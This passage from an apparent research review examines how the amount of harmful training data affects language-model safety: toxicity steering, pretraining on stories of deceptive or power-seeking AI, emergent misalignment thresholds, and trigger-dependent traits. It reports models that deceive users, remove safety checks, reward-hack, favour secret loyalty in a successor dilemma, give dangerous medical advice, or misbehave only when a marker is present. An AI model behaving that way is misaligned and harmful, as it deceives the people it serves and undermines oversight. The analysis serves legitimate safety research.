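| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

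Toxicity falls and then rises in all four columns of the table as the dose of toxic text increases. After fine-tuning, the best dose lowers toxicity by only about 2 points compared with no toxic text. After DPO, it lowers toxicity by 12 points on Toxigen and almost 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. The table doesn't report variation between seeds, so the fine-tuning dips could be noise, but it would take a lot of noise to explain the DPO dips.

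The lowest score is at a 15% dose on Toxigen and a 10% dose on RealToxicityPrompts, under both methods. Scores at these two doses differ by at most 0.6 points in every column, so the bottom of the curve looks flat. Moving from 0% to 10% raises the loss only slightly, by 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.02 after DPO.

DPO lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by only 2.5 points and its RealToxicityPrompts score by only 1.5, but it lowered the 10% model's scores by 22 and 33 points. This is surprising because the preference data, UltraFeedback, is a general collection that wasn't designed to remove toxicity. Perhaps the 10% model learned a distinct forum style that DPO can train away. That would explain why it loses more toxicity, but not why it ends up less toxic than a model that never learned the style.

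Lower toxicity also doesn't guarantee more refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, later DPO training on this same preference data made models refuse fewer harmful requests. This training could therefore make a model both less toxic and more compliant with dangerous requests.

### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues explain the fall with superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network encodes, such as a topic or a tone, and each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap.

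They measure the overlap of feature i with an entanglement score:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The v's are unit vectors, so the entanglement score runs from 0 (perpendicular to every other feature) to 1 (on the same line as some other feature). Steering the activity a distance s against the toxicity direction also moves it s|v_tox · vⱼ| along feature j, so the largest side effect is s times the toxicity feature's entanglement. Pushing toxicity down by 10 units moves some other feature by 9 if the entanglement is 0.9, but by at most 4 if it is 0.4. A model that has seen little toxic text might store toxicity in almost the same direction as a more common and useful feature, and steering against toxicity would then damage that feature too.

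To test whether more data reduces entanglement, they trained tiny transformers on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which are random processes that move among a fixed set of states. All three used the same four states with different transition rules. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, which gives 12 features, and the network had only four dimensions to represent them. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be less than

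√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

which is √(8/44), or about 0.43, in this case.

The researchers then varied the share of training data that came from one chain, training 10 networks on each dataset. When that chain was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped towards the average for the other sequences, about 0.8. This toy result supports the general claim that common features get cleaner representations, but the experiment involved no toxicity or steering. The entanglement score is also a maximum, so a single closely related feature can make it high, even if disturbing that feature wouldn't matter.

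They compared the probes of the real 0% and 25% models on 8,960 labelled texts from Toxigen. The average head's accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval). The 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the best heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, they counted about 6 toxic ones for the 0% model and 11 for the 25% model. These differences are in the expected direction, but they come from a single pair of models, and the confidence interval covers only the variation among heads.

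None of this explains why toxicity rises again after 10%. In the toy experiment, entanglement only falls and levels off. In the Olmo models, the ability to label text as toxic kept improving as the dose grew. If only the quality of the representations mattered, the 25% model should be the easiest to make safe. Li and colleagues suggest that too much toxic data may make toxicity harder to steer, but they don't explain why.

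A simpler explanation may be that post-training leaves behind some fraction of the base model's toxicity, and that toxic data lowers this fraction only up to a point. Weak steering left 88% of the clean model's Toxigen score and 33% of the 10% model's. If the fraction stays constant beyond the 10% dose while the base model keeps getting more toxic, the final score has to rise. After DPO, the RealToxicityPrompts score rose by 23% between the 10% and 20% doses. For a constant fraction to explain this, the base score would have to rise from 46 to about 57 over the same range, which is plausible because it rose from 31 to 46 between the 0% and 10% doses. Dividing each final score by its base model's score would show whether steering gets harder or there is just more toxicity to remove.

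### How much weight the 10% figure can bear

Li and colleagues chose 10% because it gave the lowest steered toxicity, then used the same scores to compare it with the clean model and with other methods. The lowest of several noisy scores is usually somewhat below the true value. If five doses had the same true toxicity and each score had a standard error of 1 point, the lowest score would be about 1.2 points too low on average. That bias is small compared with a 20-point gap, so it doesn't undermine the finding that some toxic text helped. But it matters for the choice of 10% over 15%, where the gaps are smaller than a point after fine-tuning and DPO. New training runs at the chosen dose would remove the bias.

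Training length is another problem because it grew with the dose. The 10% model trained on about 11% more text than the clean model, and the largest training set was 28% bigger than the smallest. An extra 11% of text seems unlikely to have halved the toxicity of a weakly steered model, but the experiment doesn't rule out some contribution. The researchers compared models after equal numbers of training tokens only on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from 31.2% at a dose of 0% to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%, so toxic text had little effect on general knowledge when training length was equal. Steering the same token-matched models and measuring their toxicity would have tested the main claim.

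The token totals also leave the exact doses uncertain. With 20.1 billion clean tokens, a dataset that is 25% toxic should have 26.8 billion tokens. If the 25% is relative to the clean text instead, the total should be 25.1 billion. The stated total of 25.7 billion matches neither. It implies 5.6 billion toxic tokens, which is 22% of the whole or 28% of the clean text. A nominal 10% dose would be 10% of the whole under the first definition and 9.1% under the second. That difference hardly matters when the doses are 5 points apart, but it would matter to someone estimating precisely which dose gives the minimum.

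Probably the most serious problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in far more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal replies in an argument, while C4 consists of cleaned web pages. Even if the forum text were harmless, training on it might help a model follow an instruction to be respectful, or give it a clearer internal distinction between hostile and polite replies. Replacing the original posts with versions rewritten to remove the toxicity could test this, because the rewrites would keep much of the subject matter and conversational form. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite pairs of messages from 100,000 threads in the same 4chan collection this way, while trying to keep the useful information. A 10% dose would need over 2 billion tokens of rewritten posts, though, which is far more than 100,000 pairs of messages would provide.

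### Stories about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of harmful data from toxic text. They looked at documents in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. They suspected that a model trained on many such documents learns to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then behaves this way itself when told that it is an AI assistant.

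They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining, and here it used longer and better documents and some multiple-choice questions. They also added synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems facing a dilemma. The AI systems chose the harmful option in the documents for the misaligned models and a good option in those for the aligned models.

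The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 dilemmas in the main set but not the 1,503 in a held-out set. Every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

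| Pretraining data | Main: base | Main: final | Held-out: base | Held-out: final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned AI, final stage only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 67.9 | 39.0 |
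| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| Aligned AI, final stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

Adding misaligned documents throughout pretraining, at about 1% of all tokens, raised the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned option on the main questions from 45% to 51%. After post-training, that model chose it 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model, which would have looked safer if only the base models had been tested.

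The harm lasted when the documents came late in training. The midtraining-only model was trained on 500 million tokens of them in the last 9% of pretraining. The final-stage model got the same 500 million at the very end, as half of an extra billion tokens of training. The model trained on the documents throughout got 5.5 billion tokens of them, 11 times as many, but ended up much safer than either.

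Post-training reduced misalignment by 10 points in the unfiltered model and by 23 to 28 points in the three misaligned models, so the reduction (r) was 13 to 18 points larger in the misaligned models. When the misaligned documents were spread throughout training, misalignment before post-training (b) was only 6 points higher than in the unfiltered model, and the final model was safer. When the documents came late, b was 22 or 29 points higher, which was more than the larger reduction could offset, so the final models were less safe.

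Tice and colleagues think the surprising result may have the same cause as the one in the Olmo models. One reason to doubt this is that the safety part of their post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as people asking for dangerous information, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by AI systems. It isn't obvious why a better concept of AI misalignment would make such data more effective.

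Part of the effect appeared before post-training. The model trained with misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, about 8 billion tokens, even though the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The researchers found no obvious configuration error and have no explanation for the drop. The models first saw large numbers of multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so one possibility is that the model began handling the test's format differently.

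Each model is a single training run, because each cost about $35,000. The 8-point gap is well above the variation between differently worded prompts, and it has the same sign on the held-out questions and under all four system prompts tested, but these are repeated measurements of the same two models. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the unfiltered model started from a checkpoint that another project had trained, while the model with documents throughout was a new run that read its data in a different order. The two late-insertion models started from the unfiltered model's checkpoint, so their results are better controlled, and in both of them the harmful data made the final model worse.

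The test may make the misaligned model look slightly better than it should in comparison with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an option because of its position in the list. The researchers averaged over both orders, which pulls its score towards 50%. For example, a model that chooses by position on half the questions, and picks the misaligned option on 20% of the rest, would score 35%. The researchers describe the position biases as small, so this probably accounts for only part of the gap between the two models.

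Even taken at face value, these results peak in the middle, where the Olmo experiment's dipped. In order of increasing exposure to misaligned AI, the filtered, unfiltered and enriched models finished at 31%, 35% and 27%. The filter also removed most discussion of AI, good or bad, so it changed more than the harmful dose. Three single runs can't establish the shape of a curve.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

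Filtering cut the base model's misalignment on the main questions from 45% to 31%, but most of that advantage disappeared in post-training, which improved the unfiltered model but not the filtered one. Adding aligned documents throughout worked far better, with a final misalignment score of 13%. Doing both gave 16%, so filtering added little once there were enough good examples. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

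In many of these good examples, the AI considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, so the documents also teach the model what misaligned behaviour looks like. The text that protected refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently* also presented harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism or revision. In that experiment, general prose about how AI systems ought to behave gave little or no protection. Tice and colleagues likewise found that fiction with admirable AI characters did much less than documents about specific dilemmas. Models may benefit from seeing harmful behaviour together with a correction, and raw toxic text may just be a crude way of supplying the harmful behaviour.

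*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* provides some support for this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. It compared training only on safe text with training that also included refusal examples and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. Under ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest were those that started on the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model that started on it from the beginning saw the most of it but was not the safest, so more was not consistently better.

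The same experiment shows that cleaner representations can't fully explain which models are safer. Probes separated safe from harmful text best in models trained with the rewritten material from the start, especially if a marker flagged harmful passages. Those models were also the safest under a generation method that drops any draft likely to lead to the marker, but not under ordinary generation. A clear internal distinction therefore seems to help most when the safety method uses it directly. This would fit the Olmo results, where toxic data helped steering a lot but supervised fine-tuning very little.

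### Cases where harmful data doesn't help

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found a case where removing material from pretraining data made refusal training easier, which would not happen if a model had to know harmful material in order to refuse it. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One method deleted whole medical documents, and another replaced only the medical tokens. They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

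After later training, the model with the medical tokens replaced refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Removing whole documents instead made the later training less effective, and that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity results. A model that has never learned about medicine can refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences mostly use words that also appear in harmless text, so unfamiliarity does little to identify them. Their filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. For a dangerous subject, zero may therefore be the best dose both before and after refusal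 training, provided that the developer removes the subject precisely and only needs the model to refuse it as a whole.

Harmful pretraining data can also make a model easier to corrupt. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. After training each model to give the aligned answers, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one narrow setting and measured how much the misaligned answers spread to other settings. Raising the misaligned share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100% made little difference on the easiest task but roughly doubled the spread on the hardest, from about 7% to 15%. The labels are arbitrary and the tasks involve no real harm, but the result shows that models that look equally correctable after safety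 training can still respond differently to the next round of fine-tuning.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the full series of Olmo doses with more seeds or larger models, but there has been follow-up work on the misaligned documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues hadn't tested frontier-scale models, training for reasoning, or realistic tasks in which the model acts on its own, and describes preliminary experiments with their documents on a model similar to o4-mini. O'Brien, who co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that pretraining on aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on risky advice. The group has since tried documents that explain misaligned behaviour away, with modestly positive results so far. Young describes midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model on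 documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a mode that a special marker switches on. The model learned to confine its misalignment to that mode.

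## Thresholds in fine-tuning on harmful data

Fine-tuning sets often contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can easily vary the harmful proportion from none to all. They tend to report a threshold, the proportion of harmful data at which a model starts to behave unsafely. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, published thresholds range from 10% to 75%, partly because studies define the term differently.

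### What "threshold" can mean

A true threshold is a dose below which harmful data has no effect, whereas a detection limit is a dose below which a particular test can't detect the effect. People also use "threshold" for the steep part of a smooth curve, but where that part starts depends on how steep they require the curve to be.

A detection limit can easily pass for a true threshold. If a model gives bad answers at a true rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

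r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 test questions and no bad answers, the true rate could still be about 3%. With 40 questions it could be about 7%.

In the invented example below, the rate of bad answers is 20% times the square of the proportion of training data that is harmful. This curve rises smoothly from zero and has no threshold.

| Harmful data | True rate of bad answers | Chance of seeing none in 100 | Chance of seeing none in 1,000 |
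| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 11.25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An experimenter who asks 100 questions will most likely see the first bad answer when 25% of the training data is harmful, and has almost a one in four chance of seeing none until 50%. One who asks 1,000 questions will probably see some at 10%. A true threshold wouldn't move if the test had more questions. But no test can prove that a true threshold exists, because the upper limit on the rate of bad answers never reaches zero.

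The problem gets worse if harmless fine-tuning also produces some bad answers. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on non-malicious data expressing aesthetic or scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. If the background rate is 5%, an experimenter would need about 2,200 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%, even if repeated training runs gave identical models.

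### Emergent misalignment with partly bad data

Most experiments of this kind measure emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes bad answers that come only from a loss of ability. Researchers can measure two responses to the harmful data: narrow harm, which is bad answers in the subject the model trained on, and broad harm, which is bad answers in other subjects.

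In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of bad data used to fine-tune GPT-4o. Each fine-tuning set had 6,000 examples and mixed either secure with insecure code or correct with subtly wrong health advice. They tested for broad harm with 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. Another model marked an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad health advice, but not until 75% insecure code. In either case, misalignment could begin at a lower proportion.

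They also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing it makes ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. For both code and health, fine-tuning on only 5% bad data made this feature substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

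So fine-tuning had changed the model at a dose where the test detected no misbehaviour. The 5% models might still never misbehave, because an internal change might need to reach a certain size before it affects any answer. The behaviour would then have a true threshold even though the feature had none. But Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt the 0% scores. Other models they trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet deceived users and removed safety checks more often than models that hadn't learned to cheat.

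### Zero on the wrong questions

Dubiński and colleagues found a clearer case of a threshold that depended on the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with the share of code ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained at least three models per dose and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. On the plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every dose up to 90% insecure code, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. These results alone would suggest a threshold above 90%.

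Then they asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as Python text. At a dose of 20%, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment showed up even at 5%.

Revealing this required questions that more closely resembled the harmful training data. Sampling more answers to the plain questions wouldn't have been enough, since three models already gave 2,400 answers per dose. The clean data was chat, so practically all the code in the training set was insecure at every dose. This fits the earlier hypothesis that a model's rate of harmful behavior roughly matches the share of harmful examples among the training data that resembles the prompt.

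A second experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The difference was less clear-cut in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

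In the code experiment, the average over the eight questions rose steadily with dose when the model had to answer in Python, but some questions didn't follow the average. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers at an intermediate dose than at a higher one. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three doses, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Most non-monotonic results in this field are less well replicated. Still, the researchers had eight curves to look through for each model, which raised the chance of finding a striking one.

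### Three critical levels in one experiment

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. One series used obviously wrong answers, and another, which left out code, used subtly wrong ones. They trained each of the 35 combinations with three seeds, but their tables don't show how much the results varied between seeds.

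The paper describes 10–25%, 50% and 75% incorrect data as critical in different places. Its results for obviously wrong financial advice show how it can give three different thresholds. In the table, the middle columns count answers to about 100 financial questions, and the last column gives the share of answers to unrelated questions that a grader model rated as evil.

| Incorrect data | Excellent answers | Poor or dangerous answers | Evil answers to unrelated questions |
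| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 57 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 84 | 22.5% |

The number of excellent answers drops sharply at 10% harmful data. Poor or dangerous answers first appear at 50%, and broad harm first appears at 75%. Each of these thresholds applies to one measure rather than to the model as a whole.

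The 10% level has the weakest support, because Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-4o without any fine-tuning as the zero dose and never fine-tuned a model on 6,000 correct examples. The number of excellent answers is also about the same at 10%, 25% and 50%, which suggests that fine-tuning itself caused the drop from the original model, perhaps by teaching it to write plainer answers. They write in their discussion that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold with 10–25% incorrect data, but their tables show no such rise. In code, for example, 3% of answers were poor or dangerous at 10% and 5% at 25%, compared with 4% for the original model.

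The apparent threshold at the 75% dose may reflect the test's detection limit. The published percentages fit a test of about 40 answers per model, so a model that scored 0% at the 50% dose could have a true rate of 7%. The 9.5% at the 75% dose is probably 4 answers out of 42. The difference between 0 and 4 out of 42 has a p-value of about 0.12, so these results can't show that broad harm starts between 50% and 75%. The published table of broad harm for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so it provides no additional evidence.

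The difference between narrow and broad harm is much clearer. At 75% incorrect data, more than half of the financial answers were poor or dangerous, while fewer than a tenth of the unrelated answers were evil. With code, 49% of answers were poor or dangerous at a 90% dose, and the test for broad harm detected none. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) likewise found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned during training, and that stopping early usually avoided the broad harm while keeping over 90% of task performance. A developer who monitors only broad harm could therefore miss a model that already gives dangerous advice in the subject it was trained on.

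### Thresholds from noise and short training

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into a general instruction dataset and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also fine-tuned on clean data alone, which Ouyang and colleagues did not. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which each model was deceptive. The doses are relative to the clean data, so 50% means a third of the whole if the researchers added the bad advice to a full clean set.

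| Bad medical advice | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | not reported | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | not reported |
| 50% | 26.7 | not reported |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs around 30% bad data to become clearly misaligned and Qwen only 2%. But the percentages imply a test of about 180 scenarios, so the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points. At 2% bad data, Qwen gave 7 more deceptive answers out of 180 than the clean model. Its score rises at every step, which makes a real effect more likely, but 2% is just the lowest dose in the table. Llama's score is 5 points above the clean model's at 30% but within a point of it at 50%. Llama's score also dips at 5%, which could be read as a U-shaped curve, but all of these changes are about the size that chance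 would produce.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of model. Hu and colleagues report that at a dose of only 2%, Llama scored around 40% lower than the clean fine-tuned model on a separate test of whether models state facts honestly under pressure.

Short training can also create a threshold. This may explain why, in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, 1% of the bad career advice did so little when 5% was enough for full misalignment. One per cent is only 59 examples, so a single pass takes four updates at 16 examples per update. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to its maximum over the first ten updates, so the run would end before reaching it. When they repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full set, but the least influential 1% still did very little. For the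 most influential examples, the threshold between 1% and 5% was therefore mostly due to how little the model had trained on them.

### Does more explicit harm do less damage?

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied the kind of harmful data rather than the amount. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on four entirely harmful datasets and rated how explicit the harm was in each. Each rate below comes from 1,600 answers, half from a base model and half from one with earlier instruction training.

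| Fine-tuning data | Explicitness rating | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

They call this dose-response curve non-monotone and conclude that explicitness doesn't govern broad harm. The differences between the four rates are far too large to come from chance variation in the answers, so they support a limited version of this conclusion, that explicitness alone can't account for the rates.

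The table is much weaker evidence that making harmful data more explicit would reduce misalignment. The four datasets also differ in topic, in style and probably in many other ways, any of which could determine the order. Even if the order were random, four datasets would form a non-monotonic curve 92% of the time. Each model was also trained only once, which adds uncertainty.

Other results suggest that the order isn't stable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also used medical, financial and sports advice, and found the highest rate for financial advice, at 34.5%, compared with 26.8% for medical and 27.3% for sports. Drake and Eberstadt also show that the insecure-code result depends on the training method. The results in the table come from full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights,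 the smallest version gave 10.4% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, more than extreme-sports advice gave under full fine-tuning.

Incidental features of a dataset can strongly affect results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that the effect came largely from differences in response length.

A better experiment would use one set of questions with four answers to each, increasingly explicit but matched in length and style. Some studies partly do this by varying the severity of harm within a topic. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on normal, subtly bad and severely bad versions of three datasets. Deception rose with severity for medical advice (22%, 29% and 34%) and for mathematics (24%, 24% and 31%). For code it was 25%, 32% and 27%, but the fall from 32% to 27% is only about one standard error.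 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, paired the same chemistry questions with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

Wang and colleagues instead found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain this difference. Obviously wrong advice made models more likely to give absurd or satirical answers. The grader classed these as incoherent rather than misaligned, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples.

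## When the effect of harmful data depends on the clean data

The clean part of a training set can matter as much as the harmful part. The clearest example is in *Homeopathic Learning*, where a model acquired a trait from a mixture of two datasets but not from either alone. When the training set's size was fixed, the trait was strongest at intermediate proportions. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the model least toxic at intermediate proportions.

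### A trait that needs both datasets

The main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German, because it is easy to measure. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers, which contained only numbers and no German, are the trait-linked examples. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction.

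The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave the models ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. The measured response is the percentage of answers in German when the prompt mentions Michael. With other names, the models kept answering in English. Earlier work had shown that a model can acquire a trait from another copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

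In one series, every training set had 30,000 examples, and trait-linked examples replaced clean ones. The response was 0% with no trait-linked examples, 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% again when they made up all of it. In another series, the researchers added clean examples to a fixed set of 5,000 trait-linked ones. The response rose from 0% with no clean data to 72.0% with 100,000 clean examples, as the proportion of trait-linked examples fell from 100% to under 5%.

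The rise and fall are far too large to be noise, since each point averages three training runs with 50 answers each. The exact peak is less certain, because in a second set of runs with newly generated data, the response at 30% was only 36.7% and the peak was 46.0%, at a proportion of 35%. Versions with Spanish and French had lower peaks, 27.3% and 32.7%, but also fell to 0% at both ends.

Training length can't explain the peak, because all the runs with 30,000 examples were equally long. It could matter in the other series, where adding clean data lengthened training. The researchers therefore trained on the 5,000 trait-linked examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the response stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 different trait-linked examples for about as long gave a response of at most 4.0%. They didn't repeat these checks for the smaller mixtures.

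Repetition isn't necessary either. Most runs made ten passes over the data, but a single pass over ten times as many examples gave 84.0%, compared with 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of ten-pass runs. But when the researchers removed names from all the examples, the response dropped to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

### The same pattern with other data

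*Homeopathic Learning* found similar effects in three experiments that didn't involve subliminal learning. The table shows the response on prompts or images that contain the trigger, which is the feature found only in the trait-linked examples.

| Trait | Trait-linked data alone | With clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
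| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its harmful data was reward hacking, meaning satisfying a scoring rule without properly doing the task. In one example, the rule rewards a high share of technical terms in a definition, and the answer is just a list of them. Each harmful example came with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the request and behaves well otherwise. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

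Every training set had 970 examples, so training length was constant. After training on harmful data alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. It did so for 15.7% of questions when harmful examples made up 20% or 27% of the data. In one answer, the model told someone whose niece might have swallowed a button battery to wait and not call anyone. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the misalignment rates for those two mixtures were only 4.5% and 3.7%.

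The researchers reported each run at the stage of training where its misalignment was highest, which inflates the figures a little. Models trained only on clean data scored 5.4% by this method, so the bias is too small to explain a 9-point gap, especially as it affects both sides of the comparison. But the three runs at each proportion used the same training set, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different sample of harmful examples.

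In the persona experiment, the researchers trained models on 600 examples that answered requests from a user named Michael with obsolete bird names from a book published in 1838. The clean examples answered other users with names from the same book that are still in use. Adding 20,000 clean examples made Qwen3-8B respond to Michael like someone from the nineteenth century in 71.9% of answers, according to a judge model. The judge was lenient, however. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted from a different open model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Even if the true rate for Qwen3-8B is half the reported one, the increase is large.

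In the last experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits. Its trait-linked data was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all mislabelled as 7. Adding the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network read 9.8% of them as 7, but this rose to 60.5% when training also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The effect grew even though the network saw each mislabelled image only about 8 times instead of 38, because the number of training steps was fixed.

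The same clean images also stopped the network from reading unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7. Without the clean images, it misread 83.5% of them this way. Whether the clean data made the network better or worse therefore depends on which images the test uses.

### Why clean data can strengthen the effect

Every trait-linked example in the German experiment includes a task, continuing a list of numbers, and the name Michael as a trigger. If the model trains only on these examples, the data doesn't show whether the trait, answering in German, goes with the task or the name. The researchers think the model links the trait mostly to the task, because the task is a much stronger feature than a name, so making that link takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the trait doesn't appear. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the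 name the better explanation. The model then answers in German whenever it sees the name.

Measurements of how fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activity provide some support for this. For scale, telling the original model to answer in German produces a shift of 736 units. A model trained only on trait-linked lists moved 100 units in the German direction when a question mentioned Michael and 51 when it mentioned another name, although it never answered in German. A model trained on the mixture moved 600 units for Michael and about 30 for other names. These measurements come from one model of each kind.

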